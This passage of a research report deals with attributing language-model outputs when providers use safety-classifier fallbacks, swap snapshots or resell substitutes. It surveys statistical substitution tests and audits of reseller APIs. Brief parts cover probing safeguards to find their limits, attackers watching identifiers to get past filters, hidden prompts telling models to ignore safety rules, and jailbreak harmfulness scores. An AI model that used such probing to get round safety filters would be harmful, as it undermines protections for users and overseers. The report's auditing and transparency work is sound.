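| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback | No fallback | Blocked |

The score for "Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)" can therefore contain answers from three snapshots. For a broad test this may make little difference. Suppose Opus 5.5 would score 60 on its own, Opus 5 would score 55 and Opus 4.8 would score 50. If 5% of the questions go to Opus 5 and 3% to Opus 4.8, the blended score is

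0.92 × 60 + 0.05 × 55 + 0.03 × 50 = 59.45,

about half a point below the score of Opus 5.5 alone. On a specialised biology test where 90% of the questions go to Opus 5, the blended score would be 55.5 and would mostly describe Opus 5.

The label is fair to a customer who wants to know how well the product works with fallback on, but it can't support a claim about Opus 5.5's values or abilities on a flagged subject unless the tester also publishes which model gave each answer.

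### A new classifier and the same weights

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It knew that this would block many harmless questions, but finishing a narrower classifier first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. During the summer, the company rewrote the rules for what the classifier should flag, asked experts for comments and retrained the classifier on new examples.

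Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on 7 August, reported that the update had reduced biology-related fallbacks "by about 85%" in the company's testing. This confirms the figure that circulated in the press, but it is Anthropic's own result, it covers only biology fallbacks, and the announcement does not give the number of fallbacks before or after the update. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) included the 85% cut in its coverage of new models on 1 September, so someone relying on that article could date the change almost four weeks too late.

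A narrower classifier can change the opinions that users read. Suppose a researcher asks "Fable 5" in the app whether scientists should publish research on dangerous viruses. Fable 5 agrees in 40% of its answers and the fallback model in 60%. If the old classifier flags 90% of the attempts, the observed rate of agreement is

0.10 × 40 + 0.90 × 60 = 58%.

An 85% cut leaves 13.5% of the attempts flagged, and the rate becomes

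0.865 × 40 + 0.135 × 60 = 42.7%.

Neither model's weights or opinions would have changed, but the researcher would see agreement fall by 15 points in a week and might conclude that Anthropic had made Fable 5 more cautious about publication. The size of the effect depends on the questions, and a questionnaire about taxes would probably show no effect.

The fallback model for flagged biology requests also changed that summer, from Opus 4.8 at launch to Opus 5 by 7 August. Under the broad classifier, the fallback model answered most biology questions, so replacing it could have changed the score of "Fable 5" more than updating Fable 5 itself.

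According to Anthropic's help page, the update reached the company's own apps and API on 6 August, with Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry to follow. Comparing Anthropic's API with Vertex AI could have helped to identify the server faults of August 2025. A year later, the same comparison might have shown more refusals on Vertex AI only because the old classifier was still running there.

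For cybersecurity, Axios reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer interventions per session, while Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* claims 60% fewer false positives, which is a different measure. If 70 of 100 interventions were mistaken, removing 60% of the mistaken ones would leave 28 of them plus 30 justified ones, a total cut of 42%. Anthropic also said that part of the improvement came from permitting some security work it had previously blocked, so a request can stop triggering a fallback either because the classifier has become more accurate or because the company has changed its rules.

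Two users can also get different treatment on the same day. Anthropic's verification programmes give approved organisations looser safeguards, and the company is working on using "account trust signals" for Opus 5 and 5.5. A fallback rate measured from a university's account may not apply to other accounts.

### How Anthropic labels a switch now

As of autumn 2026, Anthropic's apps automatically switch models for flagged requests by default. The user sees a notice when this happens, and a label on the answer shows which model wrote it. Like the model name at ChatGPT's Regenerate button, this label applies to a single answer.

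After a switch, the conversation stays on the older model until the user changes it back. If a researcher asks 100 questions in one conversation and the classifier flags question 31, the older model could answer that question and the 69 after it, including questions the classifier would not have flagged. If the researcher asks each question in a new conversation, a flag loses only one answer.

The classifiers also check everything the model reads, including stored memories, files and search results, so a harmless survey question may trigger a switch because of material the researcher did not type. Users can turn off automatic switching so that the conversation pauses at a flagged request instead, which is better for a study of one model.

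The API still does not switch models by default. A blocked request returns status code 200, the standard web code for success, with a stop reason that records the refusal. A program that checks only for errors would treat this as a normal answer, and a careless analysis might count the missing text as a neutral opinion. If customers enable Anthropic's server-side fallback, the response records any switch. Storing that record with the text helps prevent misattribution, because the model name in the request will still be Fable 5.

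### Is switching justified, and is concealment?

Both companies had reasonable grounds for switching models. OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex would help with serious attacks, and thezvi's *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* praised the company for acting on that possibility without waiting for proof. Anthropic's assessments indicated that Fable 5 could give substantial help to someone developing a biological weapon. The same knowledge is also useful in medicine, so a classifier can't always separate a dangerous request from a useful one. Sending doubtful requests to an older model gives most people a decent answer instead of a refusal, and it lets everyone else use the new model sooner.

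There is some evidence that switching limits what users can do. In Anthropic's cyber evaluations, Fable 5 with its safeguards performed about as well as Opus 4.8, the model that took over. But people OpenAI hired to test its monitor reported 132 cases that it should have blocked and did not. Much of the disruption from rerouting also falls on harmless users. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his customers wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions.

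Visible switching can do little harm to research, as long as the label is recorded in the data. Concealment is harder to defend. In its post of 11 June, Anthropic argued that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can probe it to find its limits, so it has to be robust. It said a hidden one could be narrower, which allowed a faster launch and very few false positives. This is an advantage for the great majority of users, who would never have encountered the safeguard.

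The people affected would have had no way of knowing. Dean Ball, a policy analyst quoted by WinBuzzer, objected that silently worse answers could damage many kinds of work, including his own. A researcher who got a poor answer might spend days looking for a mistake in their own code, or abandon a good idea. The 0.03% average is a poor measure of the effect on this group, since the flagged requests would have come mostly from people who work on AI for a living.

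Users also can't report a mistaken flag if they don't know their request was flagged. When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it asked users to report wrongly flagged requests. Its instructions, copied in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, a Hacker News thread, include a feedback command and an appeal form. While the safeguard was hidden, there were no such reports to test the claim of "very few false positives", so it rested entirely on Anthropic's own judgement.

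Other critics objected to the restriction itself. Fortune (2026) quoted Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, who argued that a company worried about accelerating AI should stop using its best model for frontier AI work and let everyone else have it. Willison welcomed the visible notices but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. Notices do not resolve either objection, but researchers can use them to tell which answers to leave out.

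Anthropic had expected that making the safeguard visible would take more time and make it less precise. By September 2026, its help page listed frontier AI development among the categories where its classifiers had the lowest false-positive rates. Outsiders can't check those rates, and Anthropic had worked on the classifiers for three months by then. But if the claim is accurate, Anthropic could make the safeguard both visible and fairly precise, and the strongest argument for hiding it applied only to the first weeks after launch.

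## Statistical tests for detecting a changed or substituted model

The Codex subscriber who found GPT-5.2 answering in place of GPT-5.3-Codex relied on a model name in a log. OpenAI wrote that name, and a provider that wanted to hide a swap could write a false one. Statistical tests avoid this problem by comparing the answers.

### Three questions that need different references

A tester needs a set of prompts and two sources of answers, a reference and the service under test. Let *P*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the reference gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and *Q*(*y* | *x*) the same probability for the service. The test has to choose between two hypotheses:

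H₀: *P*(*y* | *x*) = *Q*(*y* | *x*) for every prompt

H₁: *P*(*y* | *x*) ≠ *Q*(*y* | *x*) for at least some prompts

A false alarm is a rejection of H₀ when the two sources are the same. Testers usually accept a false-alarm rate of 5%. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference.

What a test result shows depends on which answers the tester compares against. Checking whether a service runs the claimed model requires answers known to come from that model. Checking whether the service has changed requires earlier answers from the same service. Checking whether its values have changed requires earlier answers to questions about values and a way to score the answers.

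Suppose a provider adds a line to the system prompt asking for shorter answers. The service has changed, but it still runs the claimed model, whose values are probably the same. A test that raises an alarm here would be correct if the tester wanted to detect any change, but it would mislead a tester who was looking for a swapped model.

### Comparing two piles of text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, put the problem in this form and proposed a test that uses only the text of the answers. It starts from a measure of how similar two answers are, which counts the positions where both have the same token:

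*k*(*y*, *z*) = Σᵢ 1{*y*ᵢ = *z*ᵢ}

The term 1{…} equals 1 if the tokens match and 0 if they don't. For each prompt, the tester averages this similarity over pairs of reference answers (*y*, *y*′), pairs of answers from the service (*z*, *z*′) and mixed pairs (*y*, *z*). The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, combines the three averages:

MMD = E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] + E[*k*(*z*, *z*′)] − 2E[*k*(*y*, *z*)]

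If both sources have the same distribution, mixed pairs are as similar as the others on average, and the MMD is zero.

As a simple example, suppose each answer to a political statement is one word, "agree" or "disagree". The reference agrees 60% of the time and the service 50%. Two reference answers match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Two service answers match with probability 0.50, as do one answer from each. The MMD is 0.52 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.02.

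In a small sample, chance alone can produce a value this large. To allow for that, the tester can pool the answers, shuffle them into two new groups and recalculate the MMD, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a value as large as the original, the tester rejects H₀.

Gao and colleagues tried the test on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They altered some by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits to make the model cheaper to run, and others by adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt from each model being compared, the median power was 77.4% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The test had little power to tell 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It detected every complete swap for another model, except swaps between some models in Meta's open-weight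 Llama family, where its power was about 75%.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each serving one of four Llama models from one of nine providers. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights, even though the researchers accepted both 32-bit and 16-bit versions as genuine. No audit cost more than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed for all four models. On one task, its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

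That distance does not prove that Perplexity had swapped the model. The endpoint's answers were less varied than the original's, which a lower temperature could also have caused. The test showed that the endpoint was a poor substitute for Meta's weights in research, but not why its answers differed.

### Quantised models and mixtures

A provider can make detection harder by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. If a share *ρ* of the answers comes from a substitute *S*, the service's distribution is

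*Q* = (1 − *ρ*)*P* + *ρS*,

and the discrepancy shrinks with the square of that share:

MMD(*P*, *Q*) = *ρ*² · MMD(*P*, *S*).

At a share of 20%, only 4% of the original discrepancy remains.

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared auditing methods. They mixed answers from a large Llama model with answers from its 8-bit version. When 20% of the answers came from the 8-bit version, the MMD test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, no more often than it would have for an honest provider.

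For smaller models, the test's power stayed below 20% even when every answer came from the 8-bit version, much lower than the median of 77.4% that Gao and colleagues reported. Their median also covered watermarks and coarser quantisation. In their main simulations they drew fresh reference samples, and shuffling can reduce power somewhat by comparison. A later study also found 8-bit versions of three small models very hard to detect, so the lower figure is the safer guide for that kind of change.

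The other methods that use only text did no better against quantisation:

- Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell a quantised model's answers from the original's. Accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, where guessing would give 50%. Earlier work had reached about 98% for telling different models apart.
- They asked models who they were. The models could usually name their family and developer, but fewer than 5% of direct questions about size or quantisation got a reliable answer. A system prompt telling the model that it was Llama made even the family name unreliable.
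- They ran benchmarks. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a test of general knowledge, and its quantised version 77.8%. A dishonest provider could also recognise benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model.
- They compared exact answers with sampling switched off. Across 100 prompts, answers from commercial services never matched those of the same model on the researchers' own machines.

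Differences in hardware and software between servers probably caused this. Exact matching can still work between two model names at one provider, as in the developers' Gemini comparison of May 2025.

Cai and colleagues considered trusted hardware the most reliable solution. This is a protected area of a processor that can certify which software and weights it is running. In their test with 64 simultaneous requests, it reduced the server's output by less than 3%. But only the provider can install it, so researchers can't use it to test a service without the provider's cooperation.

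### Comparing log probabilities

Among the software methods, Cai and colleagues considered log probabilities the strongest. The tester gives the reference and the service the same prompt and the same beginning of an answer, then compares the probabilities they assign to the next token. Over *n* tokens, a simple measure of the difference is

*D* = (1/*n*) Σₜ | log *p*(*y*ₜ) − log *q*(*y*ₜ) |,

where *p* is the reference's probability for the token at position *t* and *q* is the service's. If both run the same weights with the same settings, *D* should be close to zero.

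This is more informative than text because each response reveals a probability instead of one random draw from it. But *D* is never zero in practice. Cai and colleagues ran the same models on two kinds of GPU and with two software packages and found differences even in the first 20 tokens. Their comparison helps a tester judge how much variation to allow for, but it doesn't measure how often the method would detect a swap or raise a false alarm.

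The provider must also return the log probabilities. As of March 2025, OpenAI returned them for the 20 most likely tokens and Google's Vertex AI for the top five, while Anthropic returned none. Testers can't run a closed model's weights themselves, so they can only compare the service with another endpoint or with values saved earlier.

### Ranking answers with the published weights

When the claimed model has open weights, a tester can work out how typical an answer is without log probabilities from the service. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send each prompt to the service once and generate *m* = 100 answers to it with their own copy of the model.

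They then use their copy to score every answer. At each position, the copy ranks all possible tokens from most to least likely, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the answer's tokens. Answers with more surprising words get higher scores.

Let *s*ᵢ be the score of the service's answer to prompt *i*, and *s*ᵢⱼ the scores of the local answers. The position of the service's answer among them is

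*r*ᵢ = (1/*m*) [ Σⱼ 1{*s*ᵢ > *s*ᵢⱼ} + *U*ᵢ Σⱼ 1{*s*ᵢ = *s*ᵢⱼ} ],

where *U*ᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If both run the same model, *r*ᵢ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With 100 prompts, about ten values should fall in each tenth of the range. If 30 of them were above 0.9, the service's answers would be too surprising for the claimed model.

To measure the overall departure from an even spread, the tester sorts the values from smallest, *r*₍₁₎, to largest, *r*₍ₙ₎, and calculates the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

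*ω*² = 1/(12*n*) + Σᵢ [ (2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*₍ᵢ₎ ]²

A large *ω*² triggers an alarm. One audit takes 100 requests to the service and 10,000 local answers. A dishonest provider is unlikely to recognise the audit, because each prompt goes to the service only once and resembles ordinary conversation.

Zhu and colleagues averaged the test's power over substitution rates from 0 to 100%. For 4-bit versions of three small models, the average was 39% to 64%, compared with 21% to 63% for the MMD test. For 8-bit versions, the average was 5% to 13%. When they ran the same models on a different GPU, the test raised false alarms in 6% to 9% of trials, slightly above the intended 5%.

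The rank test was best at detecting hidden system prompts that told a model to ignore its safety rules, with an average power of 86% to 90%. The weights had not changed in those trials, so a positive result doesn't prove that a provider has swapped the model.

In the study, a trivial difference also caused an alarm. The MMD test flagged one provider's copy of Mistral 7B in every trial. The provider had left out a space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character out of alignment by one position. After the researchers restored the space, the test flagged the copy in 21% of trials.

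### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

Outsiders don't have the weights of GPT, Claude or Gemini, so they can't use the rank test on these models. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduced knowledge-boundary fingerprinting, a method that needs only access to the official API at some point.

Moderately obscure questions can help identify a model, because it may answer them the same way every time while other models answer differently. Most models correctly answer a question about the height of Mount Everest, so it doesn't distinguish them, and a model may give a different answer every time it is asked about an extremely obscure hill. The repeated answer need not be correct, so a model can be identified partly by a mistake it always makes about the length of a minor river.

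The method has three steps:

1. The tester asks the official model to propose obscure numerical facts, then asks about each one again under different prompts and settings. Only questions with consistent answers stay in the set.
2. The tester puts the remaining questions to the official model once more and counts how often it contradicts its stored answers. A 99% upper confidence bound on this rate, *p*₀, allows for bad luck in the count.
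3. The tester asks the service the same *n* questions and counts the answers that differ from the stored ones, *k*. The probability of at least *k* differences from the genuine model is then at most

Σⱼ₌ₖⁿ C(*n*, *j*) *p*₀ʲ (1 − *p*₀)ⁿ⁻ʲ,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* questions out of *n*. Below 5%, the tester raises an alarm.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Fang and colleagues kept 224 questions, and the official model gave inconsistent answers to 1.3% of them (about 3). That gives a *p*₀ of about 4.4%, so 16 or more differences would trigger an alarm. One reseller's "Sonnet 4.6" differed on 13.4% of the questions (about 30) and failed the test, while another reseller's differed on 5.4% (about 12) and passed.

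Across 16 commercial endpoints, the method detected all 155 substitutions that would make economic sense for a reseller, with no false alarms in 16 checks of a model against itself. A true false-alarm rate as high as 17% could still produce no false alarms in so few checks, but another 28 checks on an expanded set of models in September 2026 also produced none. One audit of Claude Opus 4.6 cost $0.24 and one of GPT-6 Astra cost $0.67, not counting the creation of the questions.

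Fang and colleagues also tested five models under six combinations of role prompt, temperature and added documents, the sort of changes an honest reseller might make. They compared KBF with the MMD test and three other methods. LLMmap sends a fixed set of questions and finds the closest match in a database of known models. ZeroPrint measures how much answers change when the prompt changes slightly, and IRIS uses the biases a model shows when asked for something random.

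| Method | False alarms in 30 checks of the genuine model | Substitutions detected, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| KBF | 0 | 60 |
| IRIS | 6 | 48 |
| LLMmap | 19 | 46 |
| ZeroPrint | 23 | 45 |
| MMD test | 29 | 60 |

The MMD test's 29 false alarms are errors only if the tester wants to know whether the model is genuine. A new role prompt or temperature changes the distribution of answers, and a researcher checking whether a service has changed would want to detect that.

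KBF has the opposite weakness. It passes a model whose factual answers stay the same under a new prompt, even if that prompt makes the model express different political opinions. It also uses the official API as its reference, so if Anthropic itself changed the model behind a name, a tester could discover this only with questions and answers stored before the change.

KBF also has trouble detecting resellers who substitute the model for only some requests. In simulations with two rounds of questions, the share of requests sent to a budget model had to reach 15% to 34%, depending on the pair of models, for KBF to have 95% power. For substitutes of a similar class, the share had to reach 22% to 55%.

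### A few strange answers in a large batch

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), released in October by TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses cases where a provider substitutes another model on a smaller share of requests. An honest provider's choice of temperature or repetition penalty tends to shift all the answers slightly. Substituting another model on 10% of requests leaves most answers unchanged but adds a few that are very unlikely under the claimed model. The method therefore adjusts for the common shift and counts the very unlikely answers that remain.

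The tester needs the claimed model's weights but only text from the service. For each token, the local copy calculates the surprisal *s*ₜ, which is minus the logarithm of the token's probability. A token with probability 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 has a surprisal of 4.61. The copy also calculates the surprisal it would expect at that position on average, *H*ₜ, and its variance, *σ*ₜ². The score of a whole answer at temperature *T* is

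*z*(*T*) = Σₜ [*s*ₜ(*T*) − *H*ₜ(*T*)] / √( Σₜ *σ*ₜ²(*T*) ).

An answer typical of the model scores near zero. The tester doesn't know the provider's temperature, so the software tries values from 0.30 to 1.80 and picks the one that brings the sum of all scores closest to zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3.

The tester sets the threshold by generating answers locally under 16 to 19 honest configurations, which vary in temperature, penalties, prompts and precision. For each configuration, the tester simulates honest audits and finds the number of extreme answers that 95% of them don't exceed. The threshold is the largest of these numbers. In one setting with longer answers, the threshold was 5, so six extreme answers out of 200 would cause an alarm.

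Mei and colleagues tested services offering two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. Their audit's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints. When 10% of 200 requests went to a substitute model, the audit detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. When they calibrated the MMD and rank tests to tolerate the same honest configurations, neither test detected 10% substitution in either of the two settings they tried. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes of computing on one GPU.

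One substitute was the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, served by Qwen's own developer. On longer answers, the test's power to detect it never exceeded 7%, even when a quarter of 400 requests went to the older model. A researcher may therefore get no warning when a company replaces a model with its predecessor.

The method also depends on the list of honest configurations. When the list left out repetition and presence penalties, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits. Another honest provider added its own system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones. A tester can add more configurations to the list, but this may raise the threshold and make the test miss real substitutions.

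### Unofficial resellers

Most documented swaps by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear in their own release notes or logs. Unofficial resellers provide much less information. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines "shadow APIs", services that sell access to closed models without disclosing how they obtain it, often in countries where the developer doesn't sell access. It identifies 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers, 116 of which conferences or journals had accepted.

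Between September and December 2025, Zhang and colleagues audited three of the services, which they called A, E and H. They tested eight models at each service (24 endpoints in total), mainly with LLMmap. Eleven endpoints (45.8%) matched a model other than the one advertised. Another three (12.5%) matched the advertised model but were unusually far from its official fingerprint.

| Advertised model | Closest match at A | Closest match at E | Closest match at H |
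|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | As advertised | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | As advertised |
| GPT-5-mini | As advertised, but distant | As advertised | GPT-5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | As advertised |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | As advertised, but distant | As advertised | As advertised |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | As advertised | As advertised | As advertised |
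| DeepSeek-Chat | An earlier DeepSeek-V3 | As advertised, but distant | Gemma-2-9B |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | As advertised | DeepSeek-Chat |

The 45.8% probably overestimates how often the resellers served a different model. In four of the eleven mismatches, the closest match was a larger or newer model, which a reseller would have little reason to supply. In two others, the closest match to "GPT-5" was GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Yet accuracy on a mathematics competition was only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5's, a much smaller drop than one would expect from such a replacement. LLMmap may have returned the wrong name from its database.

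Its error rate is also disputed. Zhang and colleagues measured a false-alarm rate of 3% in a controlled test with six endpoints, whereas Fang and colleagues got 5 false alarms in 16 checks, or 31%. If all 24 endpoints had been genuine, the test would have flagged about one of them at the first rate and seven or eight at the second. It flagged 11, which is far more than expected at the first rate but not much more than expected at the second.

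Other evidence makes at least some substitution likely. "DeepSeek-Reasoner" at A and H resembled the version without reasoning, and at A it scored about 39 points lower than the official model on the mathematics competition. The MMD test also found a difference from the official service in 40 of 66 comparisons, though that could have come from changed settings.

A model can match the expected fingerprint and still perform much worse than it does on the official API. Gemini 2.5 Flash's fingerprint matched at all three resellers, but its accuracy on medical exam questions there was about 37%, compared with 83.8% on Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers might have served the real model with its reasoning disabled or reduced. If so, the advertised name was correct, but a study of medical advice that used these resellers would still have got the wrong result.

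Safety results also differed. With one jailbreak method, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness, while the resellers' versions scored 0.67 or 0.68. A researcher using a reseller would have thought Google's model safer than it was. Many of these studies will be hard to check because four of the 17 services have since closed.

The KBF audit covered different resellers and found fewer problems. It flagged 7 of 28 endpoints. The flagged endpoints were on six platforms, six of them were supposed to be Claude models, and two were close to the threshold. Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price, and the test flagged the cheaper version on five of them and the more expensive one on only one. Zhang and colleagues found that price did not predict how far a reseller's accuracy fell below the official model's, but their sample of 24 endpoints was too small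 to rule out a connection.

### How many answers a value score needs

The tests described so far look for any difference in text or facts. For a change in values, the researcher has to compare value scores directly. Suppose a model agreed with a set of political statements 60% of the time in May, and a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 50% in June, with false alarms limited to 5%. The number of answers needed in each month is approximately

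*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With *p*₁ = 0.6 and *p*₂ = 0.5, this gives 7.84 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01, or about 385 answers per month.

If the company moves only 20% of its traffic to the model that agrees 50% of the time, the overall score falls by 2 points, to 58%, and the researcher needs about 9,500 answers per month. Cutting the effect to a fifth makes the required sample about 25 times as large, which is also why the MMD test fails when models are mixed.

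The calculation assumes that the answers are independent. At temperature zero, asking one question 385 times may produce 385 near-copies of one answer. Answers from the same conversation aren't fully independent either. If a researcher asks ten questions per conversation and the answers within a conversation have a correlation of 0.2, the required number of answers rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, from 385 to 1,078.

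A result that is not statistically significant doesn't prove that the values stayed the same. If 385 answers in each month show no difference, the 95% confidence interval extends about 7 percentage points in either direction. A researcher who wants to claim stability should report this interval.

Value scores and the other tests are most useful together. If a new snapshot starts every answer with "Certainly" but agrees with the same statements as before, the MMD test will probably detect a change while the value score stays the same. If the company instead adds a prompt that makes the model more conservative, the value score may change while KBF detects no change in factual knowledge. If the value score and factual knowledge both change on the same day, a new snapshot is the likely explanation.

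### Testing every day to date a change

Daily tests can date a change much more precisely than a monthly questionnaire. Zhang and colleagues recommend repeating a small set of identification questions daily or every few thousand requests. At the prices Fang and colleagues recorded, a daily KBF audit would cost about $88 a year for Claude Opus 4.6 and about $245 for GPT-6 Astra.

Log probabilities could further reduce the number of requests needed for monitoring. Suppose the probability a service returns for "agree" as its next token falls from 0.60 to 0.50. Two requests can reveal this change, which would take hundreds of sampled answers to establish, though the tester needs a few more requests to measure the normal variation between servers. Two 2026 papers by Timothée Chauvin and colleagues cover this kind of monitoring, one on tracking log probabilities and the other on reducing the number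 of tokens needed. The approach doesn't work if the provider withholds log probabilities, and if requests go to several models, each response provides information about only one of them.

Frequent testing also produces frequent false alarms. A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 18 a year on a service that never changed. If the tester repeats each failed test with fresh answers and acts only when both tests fail, the number falls to about one a year, provided the errors are independent. They may not be, because an unrepresentative reference sample affects every test that uses it.

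If a service changes for everyone at once and a daily test has 80% power, the tester has an 80% chance of detecting the change on the first day and a 96% chance of detecting it by the second. A staged rollout is harder to date. If the score falls by 2 points a day for five days, a tester who compares each day with the day before may miss the change because each step is too small to detect. Comparing every day with the same saved sample avoids this because the difference grows to 10 points.

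Once a company retires a closed model, testers can't collect new samples from it. The MMD test can still use saved answers as its reference, and KBF can still use its stored questions, but a tester who saved neither can't create them afterwards.

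## Records, study designs and legal duties that make attribution possible

Outsiders resort to statistical tests because an API response identifies at most part of the served configuration. The provider could identify the rest, because its software has to load a particular snapshot, system prompt and set of filters before answering. Anthropic's logs, for example, were good enough for it to count the requests that reached the wrong servers in August 2025. Outsiders would need providers to publish such records in some form.

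### An identifier and a dated log

A useful identifier would have a separate part for each component. For example, `m12-p7-r3-f9-s41` could stand for snapshot 12, system prompt 7, router 3, filter set 9 and serving software 41. If Monday's answers came with that code and Tuesday's with `m12-p8-r3-f9-s41`, a researcher could tell that only the system prompt had changed, without seeing either prompt. Stored memories and search results differ between users, so the researcher would have to save them or switch them off.

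A public log would give the date each part came into use and, during a staged rollout or A/B test, the share of users who had it. If such a log had existed in April 2025, Willison could have seen that ChatGPT's old prompt was in use before the flattery began and that only the snapshot changed on the 24th. The company could wait until an experiment ends to publish its entry, because users who know they are in a test may rate answers differently. A researcher who had saved the identifiers could then work out which answers came from the test version.

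The log would also have to keep old entries as first written. In Anthropic's list of retirements, a notice dated 4 September 2024 recommends `claude-haiku-4-5-20251001` as a replacement, though the date in that model's name is 13 months later. An August copy of OpenAI's June 2026 notice about GPT-5 recommended GPT-5.6 Sol, but by November OpenAI had changed the recommendation to GPT-6.1 Sol. Updating the advice helps customers but makes the pages unreliable as historical records.

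OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each publish some of this information. OpenAI's notes on ChatGPT are the most complete log. They cover snapshots, some prompts and thinking time, but omit retrained routers and ongoing experiments. Anthropic's apps label answers that come from a fallback model, and Google's API returns a model version.

Anthropic and xAI have been more open about their system prompts than OpenAI and Google. Anthropic began publishing the prompts for its Claude apps in August 2024. xAI published Grok's on GitHub in May 2025, after an unauthorised edit had made Grok bring up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. At that time, OpenAI and Google had not published the prompts for their chat apps, so users had to extract them.

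People can still misidentify the cause of a model's behavior when its prompt is public. When Grok wrote antisemitic posts in July 2025, many observers blamed a line about politically incorrect claims in the public prompt file. xAI instead blamed older instructions that a software update had brought back for 16 hours. A prompt file is enough for attribution only if it contains everything the company placed before the user's message.

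### Attackers, secrecy and too many entries

Detailed identifiers could help attackers. Someone trying to get a dangerous request past a filter could send many versions of it and see which ones changed the code. Anthropic made a similar argument for hiding its safeguard on frontier AI development. But if a product already announces when it has switched models, the code gives the attacker little new information. The company could also leave the filter number out of the answer and publish only the dates of filter changes.

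Commercial secrecy is a stronger objection to publishing the full text of prompts or the share of messages that a router sends to each model, which would give competitors an idea of the company's costs. From code numbers, a competitor would learn only that the router changed on 3 October, for example, and not what had changed in it.

Too many entries could also make a log useless. Ten simultaneous experiments with two versions each produce 1,024 possible configurations, but the log needs only ten entries if the code has a part for each experiment. Daily software updates on three kinds of chip would add almost 1,100 entries a year, which researchers could filter out until they needed them. It would be risky for the company to leave out entries it considered minor. Anthropic thought its load-balancing change of 29 August 2025 was routine, but it greatly increased the number of misrouted requests.

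### How long old snapshots stay available

A perfect log would date a change and help explain it, but reproducing the old behaviour requires the old snapshot. Several studies of ChatGPT's values can no longer be repeated, according to the dates in OpenAI's retirement notices:

| Study | Snapshot | Removal from the API |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-3.5, March and June 2023 | 13 September 2024 |
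| Chen and colleagues | GPT-4, March 2023 | 26 March 2026 |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-4, June 2023 | 23 October 2026 |
| "Turning right?" | GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 13 September 2024 |
| "Turning right?" | GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 28 September 2026 |
| 2024 election study | GPT-4o, May 2024 | 23 October 2026 |
| 2024 election study | GPT-4o, August 2024 | 14 January 2027 |

Access sometimes closed to new users long before it ended for existing ones. From 10 January 2024, only existing users could call the March 2023 snapshots, so a new group could not check Chen and colleagues' comparison, even though GPT-4's March version ran for two more years. "Turning right?" came out in early 2025, after OpenAI had removed the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5, so its readers could never repeat the part of the study that used it.

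Newer snapshots have been available for less time. GPT-4's June 2023 snapshot lasted 40 months, while the dated GPT-5 snapshot will last 16. At Anthropic, Claude Opus 3 was available for 22 months and Opus 4.1 for 12. A study that takes a year to run and publish may therefore describe a model that its readers can't use.

Anthropic lists an earliest retirement date for each active model, in some cases as late as autumn 2027, so research groups can plan ahead. OpenAI includes a `shutdown_date` in its list of models, so a program can check it. But OpenAI has not always kept to its own notice period. On 14 October 2026 it announced that the last two dated GPT-4o snapshots would shut down on 14 January 2027, three months later, although on the same page it promises at least six months' notice for generally available models. In the title of a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user complained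 of a shutdown "without required notice".

### GPT-4o's removal from ChatGPT

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT 15 days later, on 13 February. Only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Fortune (2026) put this at about 100,000 people, based on an estimated 100 million daily users. Some of them felt that GPT-5.2 was a poor replacement, partly because of its extra guardrails.

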